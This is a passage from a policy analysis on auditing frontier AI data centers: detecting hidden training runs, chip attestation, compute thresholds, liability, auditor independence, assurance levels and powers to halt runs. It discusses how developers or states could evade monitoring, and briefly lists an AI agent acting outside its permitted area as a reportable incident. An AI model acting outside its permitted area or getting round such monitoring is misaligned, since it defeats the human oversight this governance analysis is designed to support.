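Whistleblower programs and interviews also need no new technology, and large AI projects involve many people who might notice a false declaration. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named more than 1,200 to Gemini. But a hidden run using 1.16% of the campus might need only a small, loyal team, and Baker and colleagues warned that automation would leave fewer people who know what a company is doing. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so whistleblowing and interviews may become less effective while the technical methods are still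 in development.

### Secrets, cost and the chip maker

Developers have good reason to worry about their secrets, because a trusted cluster that can repeat a training run holds the code, data and weights in one place, which makes it an attractive target for spies. Limiting its output to a pass or fail helps against a curious auditor but doesn't rule out a break-in. An auditor could reduce the exposure by starting with power readings and hashes, and asking for re-runs only on small random samples or when something looks wrong. Developers would still have to accept some risk, because power readings and hashes alone cannot show what a model learned.

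Cost is a weaker objection to most of these methods. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about $30 million at $30,000 each, or 1% of the price of 100,000 chips, and storing traffic fingerprints is estimated to cost a similar amount. Cost is a stronger objection to replacing every chip with a more secure one. Sensors and network devices have the advantage that operators can add them to existing sites and replace them if they turn out to be flawed.

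The hardware is immature, which is a strong reason not to rely on it yet, but there is no need to wait for a perfect version. Ansari argues that it only has to make cheating cost more than compliance for ordinary companies, and leave evidence that inspectors can find when a government tampers with its own chips. Physically altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state. A hidden flaw inserted at the factory is more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run.

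Mistrust of the chip maker is the hardest to address, because an auditor who accepts a chip's signed statement relies on the company that designed the chip and created its keys. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the auditor control of the keys and taking randomly chosen chips apart, layer by layer, to compare them with the published design. Both measures would need the manufacturer's cooperation, and companies such as Nvidia guard their designs closely.

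Whether an auditor can rely on the chip maker's signature depends on who is checking whom. A US regulator auditing a US developer could probably accept Nvidia's signature and focus on whether the developer had tampered with the chips. A Chinese inspector in Texas would have little reason to trust Nvidia, as would an American inspector in Shanghai with Huawei. Those inspectors would need sensors and trusted clusters that do not depend on the chip maker, and would have to accept the larger errors of measuring from outside.

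## What would an enforceable standard for high-stakes training compute contain?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have accepted the White House's December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In their September letter, ARI and other advocacy groups asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Such a standard would have to state whom it covers, what they must do, who checks that they do it, and what happens if they don't.

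### The trigger

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a useful trigger must be a compromise between what makes a system dangerous and what officials can measure.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness | Can officials measure it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before a run | Ignores better methods and compute used after training | Mostly from developers' own figures |
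| Cluster's peak speed | Follows from the number and model of chips | Also covers sites doing harmless work | Yes, for declared chips |
| Model capability | Closest to the actual danger | Known only during or after training | Partly |
| Revenue or AI spending | Spares small companies | Says little about the model | Yes |

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about compute thresholds. Some favor them, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would combine them with more direct measures of risk.

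A standard for data centers probably needs two triggers, because operators and developers know different things. A cluster's peak speed could trigger the operator's duties, and training compute the developer's. The two numbers should match. To train a 10^26 FLOP model in 100 days at 40% utilization, a cluster needs a peak speed of:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 8.64 million seconds) = 2.9×10^19 FLOP per second

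That is about 11,600 of the example chips. Executive Order 14110 set its cluster threshold at the equivalent of 40,000 of them, so the owner of a site with 20,000 chips could have hosted such a run in 58 days without having to report the cluster. The count should also include sites that train one model together.

Revenue works better as a basis for exempting companies from the standard than as a trigger for covering them. Rep. Obernolte's office says that the July FRONTIER Act ties coverage to AI research spending so that smaller companies avoid unnecessary red tape. But an exemption for a small developer should not release the operator of a large cluster from its duties.

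Proposals for international agreements set widely different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Their bans on models would start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP of training compute. The smallest cluster they would regulate ranges from 16 H100s (about six of the example chips) to 10^18 FLOP per second (400 of them).

Any compute threshold lawmakers choose will need updating. Ansari notes that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs would use 64 times as much compute in three years. The EU lets the Commission change its threshold and add other benchmarks without a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) recommends that regulators everywhere be able to act this quickly, and that they use capability tests to recalibrate the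 compute threshold. A regulator could go further and designate a dangerous model below the threshold, or exempt a harmless one above it.

### Who is liable

Most AI laws place all the duties on the developer, but a developer can't give an auditor the right to enter a building it rents. Making the operator liable for everything would be worse, because the operator usually can't see the developer's code.

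A better rule would make each company liable for what it controls. The operator would be responsible for the chip inventory, the building, the power meters and the records of who used which machines. The developer would be responsible for the purpose of each job, the compute it declares and who can download the weights. A tenant that resells capacity would have to identify its customers. Companies could share the costs by contract but not transfer the legal duty.

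The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a procedure that would connect these duties. The developer notifies an authority before training a highly capable model, and the operator confirms that the notice exists before providing the chips. The board considers this technically feasible. Heim and colleagues compare it to the identity checks that airlines and banks perform. They add that a company supplying its own chips should not avoid the requirement by calling the work internal. In that case the same company would both file the notice and check it, so an outside auditor would have to confirm the notice.

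Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a stolen model caused the damage, a court would still have to decide whether the thief got in through the operator's server hall or the developer's accounts.

### Security requirements and records

Auditors can only enforce security requirements that they can test. As FAI suggests, a regulator could start from NIST's catalog and fill in the blanks for AI data centers. It would then have to decide whether to prescribe safeguards or results. A rule such as "two people must approve every firmware update" is easy to check but may become outdated. A rule that the site must withstand a criminal gang lasts longer, but two auditors may disagree about whether a site meets it. The standard could require the result, list safeguards that satisfy it, and accept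 substitutes only after a test. Most of the means of defending against criminals already exist, but this is not yet true for the most capable states.

The register of chips should include each chip's serial number, location, arrival date and eventual fate. The register of jobs should include the customer, the chips used, the start and end times, the declared purpose, and hashes of the code and checkpoints. If the operator sends the auditor a hash of both registers every day, it cannot later rewrite them unnoticed.

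How long records should be kept depends on how dangerous they are to store. BIS's 2025 data center rules required five years, and US financial auditors must keep their papers for seven. Power and temperature readings are cheap to store and reveal little. Nine four-byte readings per second from each of the campus's 100,000 chips would add up to about 114 terabytes a year, which would cost about €2,000 to store at the disk prices that Cankaya and colleagues assumed.

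Checkpoints are different, because every stored copy could be stolen. An auditor could check a 100-day run by re-running a sample of one-minute pieces. The developer could send a hash of each of the run's 144,000 checkpoints, and the auditor could pick pieces at random just after they finish. The developer would keep only the 600 checkpoints needed to test 300 pieces, and delete them after the audit. The hashes could stay on file for seven years.

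### The auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) is the most detailed proposal for how outside auditors should examine leading AI developers. It recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, the US regulator of public company auditors. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

The case for independent auditors is strong. Before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing had come to certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself on the regulator's behalf. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees doing this work reported undue pressure from management. But few people are available to license as independent auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI, and most of them test models rather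 than data centers.

If developers hire and pay their own auditors, they will create the same conflict of interest found in SOC 2 audits, and the small number of clients will make it worse. In finance, regulators often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor paid equally by the six companies in the White House pledge, with no other clients, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest payment by insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, but do not choose between them because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers want accurate estimates of the losses they cover, but have less reason to care about a catastrophe far above the policy limit. A levy avoids this problem, though the regulator would then need a fair way to assign auditors.

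**Rotation.** US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years, and the EU generally requires the company to change audit firms after ten. A new auditor may notice problems the previous one had grown used to, but will need months to understand a cluster of 100,000 chips. With so few qualified firms, rotating the lead auditor is more practical than rotating the firm. Brundage and colleagues would also ban lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period before they go to work for it.

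**Access and secrecy.** The auditor needs a legal right to records, staff and machines at both the operator and the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavorable conclusion if either refuses access without a good reason. Sensitive material could stay on site, where auditors would read it on monitored computers. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members can see confidential documents but take no part in decisions that could exploit them. A duty of secrecy should never prevent an auditor from reporting a violation to the regulator.

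Lawmakers also have to decide whether people can sue the auditor. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that a June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan gave licensed verifiers a liability shield. The shield could attract firms to a risky new business, but it would also give them one less reason to be careful.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits may reach the same favorable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much a reader can rely on an audit. The readiness dates for the top two levels assume that large investments began soon after January 2026.

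| Level | Length | Evidence about compute | What may remain hidden | Ready | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's own statements | Undeclared runs and any deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Allocation records and samples of training logs | Undeclared runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
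| AAL-3 | Several years | Detailed logs, compute accounting and continuous monitoring | Deception through altered hardware or monitoring systems | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware attestation and surprise inspections | New methods of evasion and unknown flaws | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests a particular system and largely believes what the company says about everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff and compares written policies with actual decisions. Auditors at both levels can find carelessness, but they assume that the company is not trying to deceive them. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine anything and watches major training runs as they happen.

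An AAL-4 auditor has to reach a reliable conclusion even if a government or a rich, determined company is cheating. This would require chips that securely record their own work, logging software that has been mathematically proved correct, and laboratories that take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Several audit teams would work separately so that corrupting one would not be enough. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible because much of this technology was not ready. They judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult.

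Their date of late 2027 looks optimistic. The estimates Ansari cites imply that secure chips would not be common until the early 2030s, although auditors could add meters and network taps to existing sites sooner. The UN board found that experts disagreed even more widely. Some thought countries could verify one another through hardware after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible.

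Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither would rule out a hidden training run. A law could require AAL-2 now and set a date for AAL-3. It should also require auditors to state the smallest hidden run they could have detected. On the example campus, an honest AAL-3 auditor might be able to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, but probably not one of 10^25 FLOP.

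### Incident reports

A company should have to report an incident even if no one has been hurt. For a data center, reportable events could include unauthorized access to weights, a group of missing chips, a large undeclared computing job, a failure of the monitoring system, and an AI agent acting outside its permitted area.

Vague definitions make it unclear what a rule covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* examines whether the Act's duty to report serious incidents covers cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission thinks it does, and the institute finds this reading persuasive, but it does not bind companies or courts.

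The example campus has about 48 hardware failures a day, so reporting every anomaly would make the important ones easy to miss. A regulator could ask for a short notice within 24 hours of a serious event, a fuller one within 72 hours, and a monthly summary of near misses. Whoever discovers an incident should report it. Otherwise, an operator that found an intruder might wait for the developer's lawyers to agree that the weights were at risk. Security teams already know how to do most of this reporting.

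### Entry, fines and stopping a run

Inspectors need to be able to arrive without notice, at least sometimes, and to visit undeclared sites. Several countries already have laws that let officials enter some data centers, but the US would need a new one.

Fines have to be large relative to what a cluster earns. Suppose the example chips rent for $5 an hour, or about $2 for each H100's worth of compute. The campus then earns $12 million a day. The June draft described by IAPP allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which is two hours' rent. A fine based on worldwide revenue, or a ban on installing new chips, would be harder to treat as an ordinary expense. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments allow only compliant companies to accumulate very large amounts of compute.

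Stopping a run is technically simple. The operator can save a checkpoint and suspend the job, and the developer can resume later with little lost work. A mistaken order would be expensive, though, because the idle chips would cost $12 million a day at the rent assumed above. The order should apply to only one job if possible, since closing the whole site could cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

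The legal grounds for suspending a run are harder to define. According to *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), the July text's definition of a catastrophic risk includes contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Officials would struggle to prove such a danger halfway through training. They could more easily prove that a developer never declared the run, the meters stopped working, or the operator refused to admit an inspector. The standard could allow a short suspension on those grounds, with a hearing before a judge within days.

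Governments that lack a law suited to shutting down AI models may improvise with other laws. According to Representative Lieu's office, the US Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Lieu and Representative Moran have introduced a bill that would require AI systems to have a kill switch.

### Inference

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing rules based on compute and found that they all start from training and that none imposes a duty on inference. This leaves a gap because a developer can improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer on each question. The paper lists this among four ways to build a leading system below a training threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model.

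*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives four reasons why a threshold for inference compute would not be enough. Researchers know less about how abilities grow with inference compute than with training compute. Several companies can divide the work among themselves. One agent can store its results for another to use. An agent that keeps learning makes inference hard to separate from training.

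*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a second, lower training threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models adapted to benefit from long computation. The example campus would pass that threshold in less than three hours, and 116 of its chips would pass it in 100 days. The rule might therefore cover far more developers than auditors could examine.

Attaching the duties to the model would be more practical. Any site that held the weights of a covered model would have to protect them, whether it trained the model or only ran it. Large inference sites would also record how much compute each customer used, which most cloud companies already do for billing. These rules would not show whether a small model that ran for a very long time had become dangerous.

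### Recognition abroad

Countries could accept each other's audit evidence and still draw their own conclusions. A German regulator might accept a chip count by an Australian auditor but decide for itself whether the site was secure enough. They would need common definitions of a chip, a job and a training run, and a common way to license auditors. This approach would avoid the argument over ownership that stalled the EU's cloud certificate.

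Recognition is hardest between rivals. Brundage and colleagues note that Chinese data laws and US restrictions could both prevent foreign auditors from seeing what they need. Joint teams could inspect sites in person and take home only agreed results. The UN board also mentions neutral data centers that the parties build and guard together. These might be useful for testing a few sensitive models, but replacing existing clusters with them would be expensive.

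### Lessons from nuclear safeguards, banks and financial audits

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. They compare each site's deliveries and removals with its stock, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. The IAEA also defines how much missing material matters, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kilograms without the accounts revealing it. Compute accounting has the same weakness, so an AI standard also needs to state how much missing compute matters and require evidence beyond the accounts.

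AI inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice. The IAEA sought wider rights of this kind after inspectors learned in 1991 that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program, partly at sites they had been visiting. AI would be harder to monitor than plutonium, which is radioactive and can't be copied. Anyone with access to model weights can copy them, and a finished computation leaves no material behind. However, a national AI regulator could impose fines and close facilities, which the IAEA has no power to do.

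The largest US banks have government examiners who work with them all year. The banks pay fees to the regulator but don't choose the examiners, who can see confidential records and face penalties for revealing them. This is a good model for AI auditors' access and pay. But an AI standard should also set a deadline for correcting each fault and a penalty for missing it, because problems can go uncorrected even after examiners find them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Bank supervision doesn't show what an AI standard should measure, because examiners can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, and nobody has an equivalent number for a safe AI model.

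Financial auditing shows that thousands of companies will let outsiders read their confidential records if the law requires it, but also that auditors may overlook problems to keep a client. In one year, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, before a fraud destroyed both firms. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

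A financial auditor can check a payment with the bank or company on the other side of it. If a developer rents the example campus, an auditor can similarly compare the developer's job records with the operator's bills. This check isn't possible if one company is both developer and operator. Financial auditors also commonly accept errors below about 5% of profit. An auditor who applied the same tolerance to chip-hours would accept a gap four times as large as the one left by a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP.

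### One year at the example campus

Brundage and colleagues recommend timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors might examine management once or twice a year, review a training run when it happens, and monitor the fastest-changing systems continuously. The calendar below applies this to the example campus. It assumes one developer rents all the chips and trains a single model for 100 days from March 1. The day counts are rough estimates, not figures from an existing standard.

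| When | Work | Auditor-days |
|---|---|---|
| January | Check the auditors' independence, agree on access and collect serial numbers from suppliers | 40 |
| Early February | Count all 12,500 servers and open 300 to check one chip in each | 50 |
| Late February | Test security controls, seal power meters and review the developer's notice of the run | 60 |
| March to early June | Follow power readings and job records, with one surprise visit | 152 |
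| June and July | Re-run 300 one-minute pieces and account for the chip-hours | 80 |
| August | Try to break into the building and the network | 90 |
| September | Interview staff in private | 30 |
| October | Make a surprise second count and trace scrapped chips | 40 |
| November | Write a draft report and let both companies correct factual errors | 48 |
| December | Send the report to the regulator and both boards, publish a summary and check repairs | 30 |

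The first count happens before the run because opening a server during training could interrupt the whole job. The October count would happen between runs or use servers already out of service.

The total is 620 auditor-days, or the work of about three full-time people. At an assumed $3,000 a day, this costs $1.9 million. Re-running the samples takes 500,000 chip-hours, which adds $2.5 million at $5 an hour. Together these cost about $4.4 million, or about 0.1% of the $4.4 billion the campus would earn in a year. This is consistent with the estimate by Brundage and colleagues of several million dollars a year for the highest levels. The total excludes building a guarded room for the re-runs, installing the meters and the companies' own staff time.

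Auditing 60 sites of this size would take about 170 full-time people. That is a large share of the few hundred people who were evaluating frontier AI in January, and many of those evaluators have never worked in a data center. Security firms and chip companies employ people with more suitable skills, but regulators would have to keep them from auditing their former employers too soon after leaving.

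### Is compute still a good proxy for danger?

Better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute. If the compute needed fell by half every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.25×10^25 in two years. The developer would need about 1,450 of the example chips for 100 days instead of 11,600. Using more compute at inference further weakens the connection between training compute and ability, although *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that many current techniques stop helping after a point.

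The best reply is that regulators only need compute to identify which models to examine. Compute is one of the few things they can measure before a model exists, and the most capable models will probably still come from the companies with the largest clusters, because better methods help those companies too. Tests can then measure how dangerous the models are. This reply is convincing for the newest models, but it doesn't answer the objection for dangerous abilities that need much less compute a few years later. Once a thousand chips are enough to produce those abilities, no standard for large data centers can control them.

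A related complaint is that fixed rules go out of date. Lawmakers could put lasting duties in the statute, such as keeping accurate records, and have a regulator set the numbers and review them every year. Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lapse when a major change makes the audit's assumptions false. These designs are sound, but they only work if someone uses them. For example, the EU's threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, although Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26.

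### Does an audit give governments and auditors too much power?

An audit system gathers valuable secrets in one place, and a government that can stop a training run might do so to punish a critic or help a favored company. The UN board calls part of this problem the "transparency-security tradeoff", because even a site's location or computing capacity may reveal strategically sensitive information.

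Auditors can limit the danger to secrets by leaving sensitive data on site, dividing the work between teams and sending the regulator conclusions instead of code. The danger from the state is harder to limit, though it would help if the government had to publish its reasons and companies could quickly go before a judge. The use of export law against Anthropic's models suggests that governments may find a way to intervene even without a standard, so written limits on their power could leave companies better protected than they are now. But those limits would offer little protection in a country whose courts do not constrain its government.

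### Would it help large companies and drive away investment?

Belfield argues that compute thresholds keep the burden small because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. But a fixed cost matters more for a company near the threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the example chips takes 27.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at $5 per chip-hour. An audit costing $4.4 million would add about 3%.

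A levy on chip-hours would largely solve this. Spread over the campus's 876 million chip-hours a year, the cost is half a cent per chip-hour, so the smaller developer would pay about $139,000. Large companies might still shape the rules to suit themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes how a leading developer offered Washington a complete framework while officials were still looking for one. Publishing draft rules and giving the regulator its own experts would reduce that influence, but probably not eliminate it.

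Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many countries adopt the same rules. The cost of the audit alone should not drive developers away. The campus uses about 1.58 million megawatt-hours a year, so a $3 difference in the price per megawatt-hour, or about $4.7 million a year, would matter more. Developers would gain less by leaving if they needed an approved audit to buy chips or sell their models in large markets.

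The power to stop a run is a greater deterrent. A developer that expects to spend $1.2 billion on a 100-day run may prefer a country where no official can interrupt it, even if interruptions elsewhere are rare. Nobody yet knows how much this risk would influence developers, because no country has combined regular data center audits with a power to halt training.
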